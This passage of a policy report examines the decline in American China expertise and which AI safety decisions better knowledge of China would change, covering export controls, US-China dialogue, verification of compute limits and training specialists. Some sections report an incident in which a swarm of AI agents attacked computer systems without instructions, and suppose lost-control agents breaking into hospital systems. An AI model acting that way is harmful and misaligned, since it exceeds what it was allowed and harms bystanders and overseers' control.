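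The caution has some basis, since Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students in China and recruited a few of them, according to the Trust. A student of Chinese history knows few secrets, so the risk comes mostly from jobs the student may hold later. China-US Focus' *America's China Expertise Gap as a Strategic Vulnerability* (2026), an opinion article, accepts that theft of research and political influence are real problems, but argues that treating every exchange as suspect leads to "strategic blindness". This argument is persuasive for language and policy studies, where the security risk is small and the government needs the graduates, but less so for chip engineering.

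### Is a critical shortage coming?

The Trust forecasts "a critical shortage of grounded China expertise within a decade" if the trend continues, because specialists will retire without being replaced. This forecast is much less certain than the Trust's student numbers, which were rising at the end of the period they cover. The Trust does not say how many specialists there are, how many retire each year, or what share of students become specialists, and a forecast of a shortage needs all three figures.

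Suppose the United States has 1,000 China specialists with 30-year careers, and about 33 retire each year. If 1 percent of 1,749 students become specialists, 17 join each year, and about 840 specialists are left after a decade. If 3 percent do, 52 join each year and the number of specialists grows. Student numbers alone are not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

Some of the loss is permanent. About 5,300 Americans studied in China in the five academic years from 2019/20, whereas about 58,000 would have done so if enrollment had stayed at its 2018/19 level. Even if enrollment recovered fully next year, few Americans in their mid-twenties would have lived in China.

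Work on Chinese AI requires far fewer China specialists than the United States needs as a whole. If 80,000 Hours is right that fewer than 100 people work full-time on coordination with China in AI governance, ten recruits a year would replace all of them within a decade. Ten people are about 0.6 percent of the Americans who studied in China in 2023/24. The field could therefore probably find enough recruits even now, if enough of those students stayed long enough to learn the language and are interested in AI. It has to compete for them with intelligence agencies, banks and law firms.

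### Who is learning Chinese?

In 2015 the Obama administration wanted a million American schoolchildren to be learning Mandarin by 2020, according to The Economist's *Why fewer university students are studying Mandarin*. Interest at universities had already peaked. Enrolments in Chinese fell by 26 percent between 2013 and 2021, according to the South China Morning Post. The newspaper adds that the source of the figures, the Modern Language Association, has released none for later years.

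This decline partly reflects a general fall in foreign language study. Enrolments in Chinese fell by 14.3 percent from 2016 to 2021, while those in all foreign languages fell by 16.6 percent, according to the association's figures quoted in Pinyin News' *US postsecondary enrollments in Chinese trending down*. *Lost in Translation* (De Socio, 2026) cites students' concern with careers as one reason for the general decline. The drop at graduate level, from 1,266 enrolments to 892, matters more for the supply of specialists, because few undergraduates learn enough Chinese to read a regulation. Universities could still teach more graduate students if more applied, since 54 institutions offered Chinese at that level in 2021, two more than in 2009.

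Other English-speaking countries are not filling the gap. In Britain, 35 percent fewer students were studying Chinese in 2023 than in 2016, and the number of New Zealand high school students learning it has fallen steadily since 2020, according to StratNews Global's *Declining interest in Mandarin amid geopolitical tensions*. Two 2026 articles come from China Daily, which belongs to the Chinese state, and the state would like foreigners to study China more. *Asia studies falls behind in Australia* covers an analysis that found significant gaps in Australian teaching about China's language and culture. *Chinese culture attracts more US students* is more hopeful and reports that American applications to Duke Kunshan University, a joint campus near Shanghai, are rising. Its source is the university, and it doesn't say how many Americans enrolled.

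Course enrolments also leave out people who learned Chinese at home. About 1 percent of Americans, or roughly three million people, speak a Chinese language at home, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). The United States has many Chinese speakers, but far fewer who can read a legal text closely. Speakers with relatives in China may also find it harder to get a security clearance.

### People who know both China and chips

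The Trust's findings don't show whether people who understand both China and semiconductors are becoming scarcer. These people can be China specialists who learn about chips or engineers who read Chinese and learn about policy, and different things limit the supply of each.

The drop in the number of people studying in China mainly reduces the number of China specialists who could later learn about chips. American engineers face stricter security rules than humanities students and would probably benefit least from reform, because both the Trust and China-US Focus propose relaxing the rules for the humanities and social sciences first. Taiwan may even be a better place for engineers to study, because they can learn Mandarin close to TSMC, although they will learn much less there about how a ministry in Beijing deals with a company like Huawei.

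Many engineers who read Chinese are from China. The number of Chinese graduate students in the United States, in all subjects, fell from about 137,000 in 2019/20 to 114,000 in 2025/26, according to Huxiu's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026). This 17 percent drop is much smaller than the drop in Americans going to China. However, the US government checks Chinese applicants in "critical fields" more strictly, and a 2020 proclamation can bar people who have studied or worked at institutions that support the Chinese military. The US has refused visas to applicants from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, all strong in engineering.

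The decline will probably continue. Between May and August 2025 the United States issued 40,034 student visas to Chinese citizens, 34 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to Caixin's *特朗普再上台后中国留学生获签数量大减* (2026). Childs reports that the number of Chinese graduate students fell by only 5 percent in the following academic year, but that total includes students who arrived earlier and will soon finish.

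Most of these graduates will never work on policy. Those who remain Chinese citizens can work for research groups and chip consultancies, but they generally can't take the government jobs where they are most needed. Sihao Huang and Alvin Graylin, the two analysts in this field with the broadest knowledge, took unusual routes into it, so figures on degrees and language courses are a poor guide to how many more people like them will appear.

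### Access to Chinese sources

Specialists outside China depend on Chinese sources they can read from abroad, and in 2023 China restricted access to some of them. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database, holds an estimated 90 percent or more of the scholarly works published there, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). In March, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) imposed new oversight on some of CNKI's content. On 1 April, foreign users lost access to theses, conference papers and patents, according to the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). They also lost access to official statistics. The
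restrictions affected libraries in Europe too, including users of the German service CrossAsia.

The main journals database stayed open, according to the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*. The regulator had investigated CNKI because it held sensitive information about major projects and core technologies. Chip analysts hope to find this kind of information in engineering students' theses, which may describe equipment that a laboratory's industrial partner never mentions.

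The restrictions on CNKI lasted about a year. Access began to return in mid-March 2024, and the University of California's libraries expected full access by late April, according to CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). The distributor's notice, East View's *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored*, lists the restored content as theses, conference papers, yearbooks, a legal database and Chinese standards. Patents aren't on the list, but patent offices publish them. So the 2023 cut-off is no longer good evidence that foreigners can't read Chinese research, though it shows how quickly the regulator can cut off access.

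Business data also became harder to get. By July 2023, foreign users had lost access to the company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha and to the financial data service Wind, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). Analysts use such databases to find out who owns a company, which export licensing officers also need to know. Other records were still available in 2026, when Kondi used Chinese government documents to trace restricted Nvidia chips.

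Outsiders have more trouble noticing what Chinese authorities delete or never publish. The Trust reports that censorship and political pressure increasingly affect Chinese media, official data and universities. A foreign researcher can detect a deleted notice only if someone saved a copy, and can't search for a decision that officials shared only among themselves.

### What can AI translation replace?

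Students have less reason to spend years learning a difficult language if software can translate it. Chinese universities are already cutting foreign language courses, partly because of AI translation, according to the Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Speaks With Rest of World About Chinese Universities* (2026). In the United States, enrolments in Chinese peaked nine years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI did not start the decline there. QS Insights also reports that language courses were struggling long before AI.

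AI is now a serious substitute for a human translator when the text is already on the screen. Asia News Network's *Chinese foreign language majors face uncertain future as AI replaces basic skills* (2025) puts its accuracy above 95 percent, at 1 percent of the cost of human translation. That is often good enough for ordinary business documents, but a few errors can spoil a legal text. If 95 percent accuracy means that 19 of every 20 sentences are right, the chance that all 20 of a regulation's main provisions are right is only 36 percent (0.95 to the power of 20). With 99.9 percent accuracy, that chance rises to 98 percent. The 95 percent figure dates from July 2025, and models have improved since, so the error rate is probably lower now.

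Even a perfect translation keeps the ambiguities of the original. For example, the Chinese word anquan can mean either "safety" or "security", and an AI model can't identify which one officials meant from the word alone.

Cheap AI translation largely removes the bias towards striking documents that comes from having few translators. A research group can now translate every notice a ministry posts, including routine ones. AI also lets chip engineers who know no Chinese read tenders, patents and company reports. This may be its greatest benefit to the field, because so few China specialists understand chips. Production figures also take less political context to understand than a Party speech. They still need checking, since large numbers in Chinese are written in units of ten thousand (万). For example, 4.5万片 means 45,000 wafers, and a conversion error can make an estimate ten times too high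 or too low.

Finding the right text is harder to automate. An AI agent can search thousands of official pages and save copies before anyone deletes the originals, which no human analyst has time to do. But it could not have read the theses that CNKI closed to foreigners in 2023, and it can't tell from public websites how much remains unpublished.

A reader also has to know how much influence an author has. AI can easily look up formal facts, for instance that scholars wrote the Model Artificial Intelligence Law and that it is not binding. It could probably also learn from publication records that Zhou Bowen's laboratory does far more safety research than Huang Tiejun's academy, although their speeches sound alike. Finding out whether a minister listens to either man is much harder. Singer and colleagues could not identify the ministry behind CnAISDA even after a long search of Chinese documents.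 An AI model given the same documents would have no better evidence, and might make a plausible guess that a reader who doesn't know Chinese could not check.

Some knowledge was never written down. Chen (2026) describes in the South China Morning Post how American scholars of the reform era spent months or years in China, visiting remote towns and interviewing officials and ordinary people. This kind of contact still matters for AI policy. Party leaders never announced that they had assigned the NDRC to coordinate AI policy, so someone who read everything the NDRC published could miss its role. Officials can mislead a visitor or exaggerate their own importance, but a specialist who knows several of them can compare their accounts.

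AI can therefore make up for a decline in language classes much better than for a decline in time spent in China. A specialist who has never lived there and works only from public documents has a much smaller advantage over AI than one with contacts in the ministries. A good reader of Chinese can still supervise AI by checking the few sentences a conclusion depends on, which covers far more documents than translating them all by hand. Someone who doesn't read Chinese can compare translations from two models, but both models may make the same mistake.

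The draft export controls of October 2026 offer a fair test of how well AI can analyse Chinese policy, because no model can have learned the outcome in training. Before the final list appears, AI models and specialists could both predict how the ministry will treat new open-weight models and which technologies it will drop. If AI did as well as specialists with good contacts in Beijing, those contacts would be less valuable than the specialists believe.

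## Which AI safety decisions would better knowledge of China change?

A fact about China matters to a decision only if knowing it would change the decision. In late 2026, governments and AI companies face at least four decisions that seem to depend on such facts: how far American companies can slow down, what Washington and Beijing should discuss, whether a limit on large training runs could be verified, and how to respond to a dangerous model or an accident in China. Some facts that analysts have worked hard to establish would barely affect these decisions.

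### How far can American companies slow down?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. His second is that, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

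China limits how much time Amodei thinks is available. As Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports, the essay argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei therefore wants to hold China back as well. The essay asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The argument combines premises about AI with premises about China:

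| Premise | Subject | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| An extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk | AI | Experts disagree |
| American companies are far enough ahead to give up some time | Both | Within a few months for released models, poorly for unreleased ones |
| Chinese companies would keep going if American ones slowed down | China | Poorly |
| A Chinese lead would be dangerous | Both | Poorly |
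| Tighter controls would lengthen the American lead | China | Fairly well until about 2030, poorly after that |

CAISI's tests in 2026 put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind the best American ones. That lead is shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for, so by his rule American companies could not take that much time unless China slowed down too.

They could take smaller measures without losing their lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about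 three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges, but a six-month lead would be longer than either delay, even if Chinese companies didn't slow down at all. A better estimate of the lead would therefore change the decision about a waiting period only if the lead turned out to be much shorter than it looks.

Lifland thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about AI, specifically how long it will take to make very capable systems safe. Learning that the lead is ten months rather than eight would probably not change either one's mind.

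How much Chinese companies depend on American models matters more. Anthropic says its Chinese rivals are closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), according to Seth (2026), *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. If Anthropic is right, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this as an advantage of slowing American companies first.

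Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and work at half speed for a year, so they make six months' progress. If Chinese companies still make a full year's progress, the lead shrinks to two months. If half of Chinese progress comes from copying American models and that half slows in proportion, Chinese companies make nine months' progress and the lead shrinks to five months.

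Outsiders don't know how much of Chinese companies' success comes from copying. Anthropic has a commercial reason to attribute its rivals' success to it, and Chinese companies have reasons to deny it. Officials who overestimate China's independence may reject a slowdown that the United States could make without losing its lead, and companies will then build dangerous systems sooner than necessary. Officials who underestimate China's independence may agree to a slowdown that unintentionally gives up most of that lead.

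### Would a Chinese lead be dangerous?

Amodei fears that the Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". This is partly a claim about safety work inside Chinese companies, which outsiders can barely observe. Amodei also fears that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but objects that "lead" is too vague to support this conclusion. A Chinese company could have the best model for a month without giving China's army anything new. Drones also require minerals, factories and trained engineers. A lead would matter if it gave one side a specific ability that the other could not counter, such as breaking into weapons systems that American defenders could not protect. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly complains that American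 policy came to be based on the fear that China would use advanced AI to gain "unspecified advantages".

This objection is right about ordinary models but weaker if AI soon builds its own successors, because a short lead could then grow quickly. Knowing more about China would not help predict whether it would. It would help more with a danger that Bauschard takes from a 2025 report by FP Analytics. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to AI as capable as people, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Knowing how Beijing would react matters more the longer the lead Washington tries to build.

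### Do tighter controls hold China back?

Anthropic attributes part of the democracies' large lead in compute to export controls. Opponents argue that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Chinese companies have little reason to use Huawei's weaker chips if they can buy from Nvidia, but when they can't, they give Huawei money, engineering feedback and a reason to improve its software. Eventually, opponents argue, China would have its own supply of chips, and the US could no longer limit China's compute by withholding exports.

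Chinese firms are buying more domestic chips, but US export controls are not the only reason. Loosening the controls did not restore China's dependence on Nvidia. Few Nvidia H200s reached mainland China even after Washington allowed their sale, while Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips.

In Rhodium's scenarios for 2030, strong domestic production adds about as much to Chinese compute as access to American clouds does. If tighter controls cut off that access, they would have to cause the entire difference between weak and strong production for China to be no worse off by then. They could still backfire in the 2030s, so the case for them is strongest if the most dangerous period comes soon. Amodei worries about what a swarm of agents could do within 6 to 12 months. Someone who expects the danger in 2040 has good reason to take the argument about self-reliance more seriously.

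Controls may also make cooperation harder. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained in the state-owned Global Times that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. But less than two weeks after the commerce ministry's comment, Beijing agreed to a channel for AI incidents, so existing controls did not prevent modest cooperation. China might be less willing to accept inspections of its data centres while the United States is trying to keep chips out of them.

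### What should the two governments discuss?

The Chinese and US governments held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

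Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for November in a speech on the 10th, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi were to advance the dialogue at a meeting in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of them. Just before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Both accounts predate the summit, so they do not establish whether the November round took place, who attended or what it achieved.

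The choice of topics for a dialogue depends on which Chinese officials attend. A dialogue under the trade mechanism probably gives the Ministry of Commerce a large role, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and institutions such as Shanghai AI Laboratory know much more about testing models. If American model testers meet only trade negotiators, they will learn little about testing, and the negotiators may want to talk about chips.

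Even the right officials could misunderstand each other. An American who asks how China tests models before release may hear about the CAC's security assessment and wrongly conclude that it has a pass mark for help with weapons or loss of control. Human control is a more promising subject because TC260's safety framework also lists it as a principle. Tests of whether a model resists shutdown are suitable too, since sharing the method gives a rival little help in building weapons. Detailed results on biological weapons are much riskier to exchange because they show which models and methods would help an attacker.

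Several American groups have proposed an agenda for US-China talks on AI. IAPS favoured cooperation on loss of control before the May summit. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the September talks to help create more time for research on controlling AI, and proposed that the two presidents issue a joint statement afterwards. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to get used to talking before an emergency. They note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

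The most useful next topic is probably how to define an incident. The two sides could start with the attacks by the swarm of agents that worried Amodei. Those attacks did little economic damage but involved very alarming behaviour. They would have triggered an alert under a threshold based on AI agents attacking targets without instructions, but not under one based on damage. If each government assumes a different threshold, one may interpret the other's silence as concealment.

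Better knowledge of China would not change the decision to set up the channel. It could prevent a crisis if Beijing is serious, and if Beijing cares mainly about appearances, the United States loses little except some staff time, as long as its alerts don't reveal secrets. Chinese leaders' seriousness matters much more for commitments that would require the United States to give something up. Washington may also be an obstacle to those commitments. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because of the American lead.

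### Could anyone verify a limit on large training runs?

A longer slowdown would need an agreement that each side could check. Fudan University's analysis of an Anthropic proposal for a pause points out that leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification, so the United States and China would both have to take part. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND recommends that Washington develop the necessary tools now and improve its view of computing power at home and abroad.

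Estimates of China's total chip stock are far too imprecise to detect violations of a limit on training runs. If an agreement banned runs above 10^26 operations, a violator could reach that limit in 90 days with about 32,000 chips comparable to the H100, as calculated earlier. The uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total is more than 90 times that number. Even the low end of its estimate for diverted chips would be enough for six such clusters.

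A company that can wait a year needs only about 8,000 chips for the same run, which makes cheating easier to hide. A run ten times as large would need 320,000 chips for 90 days, or about 11 percent of ChinaTalk's central estimate of the Chinese stock, so inspectors would have a better chance of noticing it. An agreement could therefore tolerate some uncertainty about small violations if only much larger runs were dangerous, but not if better training methods made small runs dangerous too.

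Inspectors would need a list of large data centres and the right to visit them at short notice. If China declared 1,000 sites and inspectors visited 100 a year at random, they would visit about 25 during a 90-day training run and have a 2.5 percent chance of visiting the site where a prohibited run was under way. If they visited only the 50 largest sites and the run was at one of them, the chance would rise to 50 percent. Inspectors would not find an undeclared site under either plan.

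The signal timing that CSET studied could show roughly where a chip is between visits. The chip has to answer the signal, so Huawei would have to build this function into its chips. The location would not reveal what the chip was doing, since the same hardware can train a model or answer customers' questions. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute companies use for AI research, which would be even harder to verify because inspectors would have to distinguish research from other work at every large site.

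Some Chinese compute would be easier to check. More than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's total is in other countries, where host governments could demand records from cloud companies. Advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) come from only a few factories, so inspectors could count new chips leaving the factory more easily than they could find existing ones.

Amodei's idea of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies could add evidence about what the chips were doing. But it would work for China only if China could trust the evaluators at American companies, and the US government would hesitate to admit Chinese evaluators. American companies have far more chips than Chinese companies do, so China would find it even harder to rule out a secret run on 32,000 chips.

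Outsiders don't know whether Chinese leaders would accept such inspections, which terms they would insist on, or whether a civilian ministry could open military sites. If Washington is too trusting, American companies may slow down while a Chinese company secretly continues. But if Washington assumes that Beijing will always refuse, it may never propose an agreement that would have reduced the danger for both countries.

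### How should governments respond to a dangerous Chinese model or accident?

Once a Chinese company has published a dangerous open-weight model, knowledge of Chinese politics helps other governments very little in responding to it. They can test the model, warn the makers of vulnerable software and ask websites to stop hosting it, although copies will remain. They would do the same for an American model. The facts they need are mostly technical, such as which flaws the model can exploit and whether its biological advice is accurate.

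Knowledge of China is more useful before a model is released. If the American and British testers of Kimi K3 had found a serious biological danger just before its release, they would have had to decide quickly whether to call Moonshot AI, the CAC or the Ministry of Commerce. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 suggests a company may be willing to wait without a public demand from abroad. It is not known whether Chinese officials took part in that decision. The proposed export controls may give the Ministry of Commerce new power over such releases.

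A public accusation could lead Beijing to defend a release that the company would have postponed after a private call. But a private call to someone without authority could waste the days left before the release. Officials can reduce both risks by identifying the right contacts in advance, which costs little compared with most intelligence work.

An accident could be harder to interpret. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of AI agents, which then break into American hospitals' computer systems. Investigators might trace the attack to the company's servers within days but still be unable to tell whether the company or the state had ordered it, or whether it was an accident. If the company was hiding the accident from Chinese officials, they might not know either.

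American defenders would disconnect the affected systems and close the security holes no matter who, if anyone, gave the order, but the answer affects what the government does next. If it mistakes an accident for an attack, it may retaliate against a country that needs help to stop its own agents. The opposite mistake may lead it to share details of its defences with the attacker. A prompt warning through the incident channel would be good evidence of an accident, but not proof, because an attacker could send one as cover.

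### Which missing facts matter most?

This ranking is a judgement based on how likely a fact is to change a decision and how much harm the wrong decision could do.

| Rank | Missing knowledge | Why it ranks there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether Beijing would accept inspections of its largest computing clusters, and who could commit it to them | Decides whether a slowdown of a year or more could be safe for both sides |
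| 2 | How much Chinese progress depends on American models | In the example above, decides whether a year at half speed costs six months of the lead or three |
| 3 | Who in China can delay a release or answer an alert | Would almost certainly change whom officials call, but the harm is usually limited to one emergency |
| 4 | How far ahead American companies are in dangerous abilities, including those of unreleased models | Matters for a slowdown of about six months to a year, much less for shorter or longer ones |
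| 5 | How carefully Chinese companies train and guard their strongest models | Changes the risk of an accident under a Chinese lead, but not the military risk |
| 6 | Where the largest clusters are | Essential for enforcing an agreement, but negotiations can begin without it |
| 7 | A more precise total of China's chips | Even the lowest estimate leaves enough for many large training runs |

The chip total ranks last here, even though more analysts study export controls than any other subject in the field. A better total would still help officials judge whether the controls work. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only in the 2030s would rank forecasts of Chinese production near the top, because the strength of the self-reliance argument depends on those forecasts.

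Documents are unlikely to show which inspections China would accept, because its leaders may not have decided and their answer probably depends on what the United States offers in return. American diplomats could learn more by proposing a small reciprocal test, such as letting neutral inspectors confirm the number of chips at one civilian data centre in each country. A refusal would be hard to interpret, but a detailed counter-offer would show which ministry was responsible and what it wanted to protect.

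## Would more specialists lead to better decisions, and how could they be trained?

Specialists could probably establish some of the missing facts, such as which Chinese officials can delay a model's release, but decisions would improve only if decision-makers used those facts. Sceptics have several reasons to doubt that they would, and some of those reasons also affect which kinds of training are worth funding.

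### Do officials listen to the specialists they have?

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick delayed restrictions that President Trump had approved three times. The restrictions targeted companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If the unnamed sources are right, better analysis would not have helped, because the president had already approved the restrictions.

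Leaders can also sideline their own specialists. In *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, attributed many of BIS's problems to its leaders' "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff". She belongs to the opposition, but BIS employees also described being overruled.

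However, leaders sometimes change their minds or lose an argument, and then the government needs people who know what to do. The remote access rule came out about a week after the Axios story on Lutnick. Its drafters had to decide when several data centres count as one, and a mistake would have given companies an easy way around the rule. Specialists can't make a cabinet secretary act, but they can improve the policy when one does. A government that starts training them only when it is ready to act will have to wait years for them.

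### Commercial and political interests

American policy on selling chips to China changed direction repeatedly between April 2025 and November 2026. The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 and then allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 it began allowing sales of the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic. In May 2026 it cleared sales to roughly ten Chinese firms, according to a Reuters report cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan*. In November 2026 Nvidia announced it would stop selling the chips in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

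The chips did not change during those 19 months, and interests explain so many reversals better than new information about China does. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the H200 arrangement as a deal between Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that gave the government a 25 percent tariff on the sales. Huang had called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". People who wanted to deny computing power to Chinese laboratories objected strongly, without success. The sales ended only after Huang resigned amid a scandal and the government issued new export rules.

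Warnings may have had more effect in October 2025. The day before a meeting with President Xi, Trump said he would discuss selling China the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. White House officials and members of Congress criticised the idea, and the two presidents did not agree to a sale, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit*. If the criticism was the reason, its effect was limited, because the administration approved H200 sales to China that December.

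A less dramatic case links a warning more closely to a change in policy. In June 2026, American officials worried that Chinese companies were buying banned Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad, and new guidance followed that was meant to close the loophole (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). The best example of a warning that didn't change policy is the Affiliates Rule of 2025, which BIS reportedly issued despite its career staff's warnings.

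The administration gave up little with the June guidance, since it had already decided to keep Blackwell chips out of China. Stopping the H200 sales would have meant giving up revenue and offending a powerful company. Specialists probably have the most influence when leaders agree on a goal but don't know how to achieve it, which is the case for much of the work on testing models and verifying agreements.

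### When specialists disagree

More knowledge does not always produce agreement. In Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, experts who know China well disagree about how open American science should be to it. Specialists can also accept the same estimate of Chinese chip production but disagree about export controls because they expect AI to become dangerous at different times, and hiring more people who read Chinese would not settle when that will happen.

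Officials can still benefit from knowing which part of a disagreement is about facts. They could ask each specialist for a forecast, a level of confidence and a recommendation, in that order. If two specialists expect Huawei to make the same number of chips, the official can ask why their recommendations differ instead of commissioning more studies of Huawei. ChinaTalk's *CSET* praises the center for stating how confident it is in its claims and recommendations, and describes this as rare in policy writing. The article also credits CSET's research with transforming the debate on chip controls, but it is a friendly profile and doesn't trace any particular rule to that research.

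A government that hires specialists with similar views may mistake their agreement for certainty. It should probably look for people who disagree about AI risk as well as people with different skills.

### Does studying a rival encourage competition?

Much of the American demand for knowledge about China comes from people who want the US to stay ahead. In July 2026, analysts urged Congress to slow China's technological progress and speed up America's (Magnier, 2026, *US must act quickly to counter China's growing tech progress, lawmakers told*). 80,000 Hours warns that national security think tanks may face pressure to serve policymakers' desire for a strategic advantage. More specialists at these think tanks could produce better arguments for a technology race with China.

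Analysis can also make China more secretive, so an analyst who publicises one document may make the next harder to find. James Mulvenon, an American analyst of China, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that Chinese plans disappear from the internet when they attract too much attention in English (*Countering the People’s Republic of China’s Economic and Technological Plan for Dominance*, 2022).

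The main reply is that ignorance can also encourage a race, because officials who can't tell how close a rival is may assume the worst. The same research can also support different policies. A 2023 CSET study found that Chinese scientists were working toward artificial general intelligence, and called for monitoring as a foundation for "outreach and mitigation". An official could use that finding to argue for faster American development or for talks on safety. Whether expertise encourages a race depends partly on who employs the specialists and what questions they must answer, so funders worried about a race have a reason to pay for work outside national security institutions.

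### Comparing the remedies

No study compares the possible remedies directly. The costs and times in this table are rough judgements, except for the student costs, which come from a guide that 80,000 Hours largely wrote in 2018.

| Remedy | Cost | Time to take effect | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored language and exchange funding | About $20,000 a year per student in Beijing, plus administration | Several years | Cold War exchanges trained many Soviet specialists |
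| Clearer guidance on security clearances | Very low | Months to a year | None yet |
| National monitoring centre | Perhaps $60 million a year | Two or three years | A Cold War translation service had a good reputation |
| Shared translation | Low | Months | Many analysts already use existing translations |
| Fellowships | Mostly stipends and supervision | One or two years | Several successful alumni, who might have succeeded anyway |
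| Teaching China specialists about AI and chips | Low | Under a year | A few individual careers |
| Teaching chip engineers about policy | Low, if they don't learn Chinese | Under a year | A few individual careers |
| Hiring Chinese-born researchers | Ordinary salaries | Months, for jobs without a clearance | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |

The best choice depends on when the important decisions will come. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years should favour the quick remedies, because a student who starts Chinese today won't be ready by then. Over ten or twenty years, exchanges matter more, because none of the other programmes can replace specialists who have lived in China.

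### Exchanges and security clearances

The US-China Education Trust makes eight recommendations but does not estimate their costs. The most expensive is probably to restore State Department and Education Department funding for language study and research in China and add a new fellowship for serious scholars. The cheapest is for agencies to explain how security clearances work and which contacts in China raise concerns. The Trust also wants senior officials to publicly endorse study in China, and the two governments to hold regular talks on education, as they already do on trade and military communications. Its other proposals cover travel advice, research security, American academic centres in China and better access for American researchers.

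Rosie Levine of the Trust and Rush Doshi want the American and Chinese presidents to back specific programmes such as Fulbright. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow’s China Experts*, they argue that Xi's endorsement would give participants some protection from the Chinese security services. Students have some reason to want this protection, because the US government considers two American academics who travelled to China for work to be wrongfully detained.

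Levine and Doshi cite the International Research and Exchanges Board as a precedent. The United States set it up in 1968, and it sent generations of American scholars to the Soviet Union. It shows that exchanges can survive a bitter rivalry, but it is weaker evidence that exchanges improve policy, because nobody can observe how American leaders would have acted without those scholars.

In September 2026 Xi offered to welcome 100,000 American students (Pak, 2026, *Xi said China would welcome American students for exchanges. What's the reality?*). That is 57 times the number who studied in China in 2023/24. But the trips that China began to subsidise in 2023 mostly lasted one to three weeks, and a hundred people who stayed for two years would probably do more for this field than 100,000 who stayed for two weeks. The Trust expects the subsidised trips to have no direct effect on the supply of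 specialists for some time.

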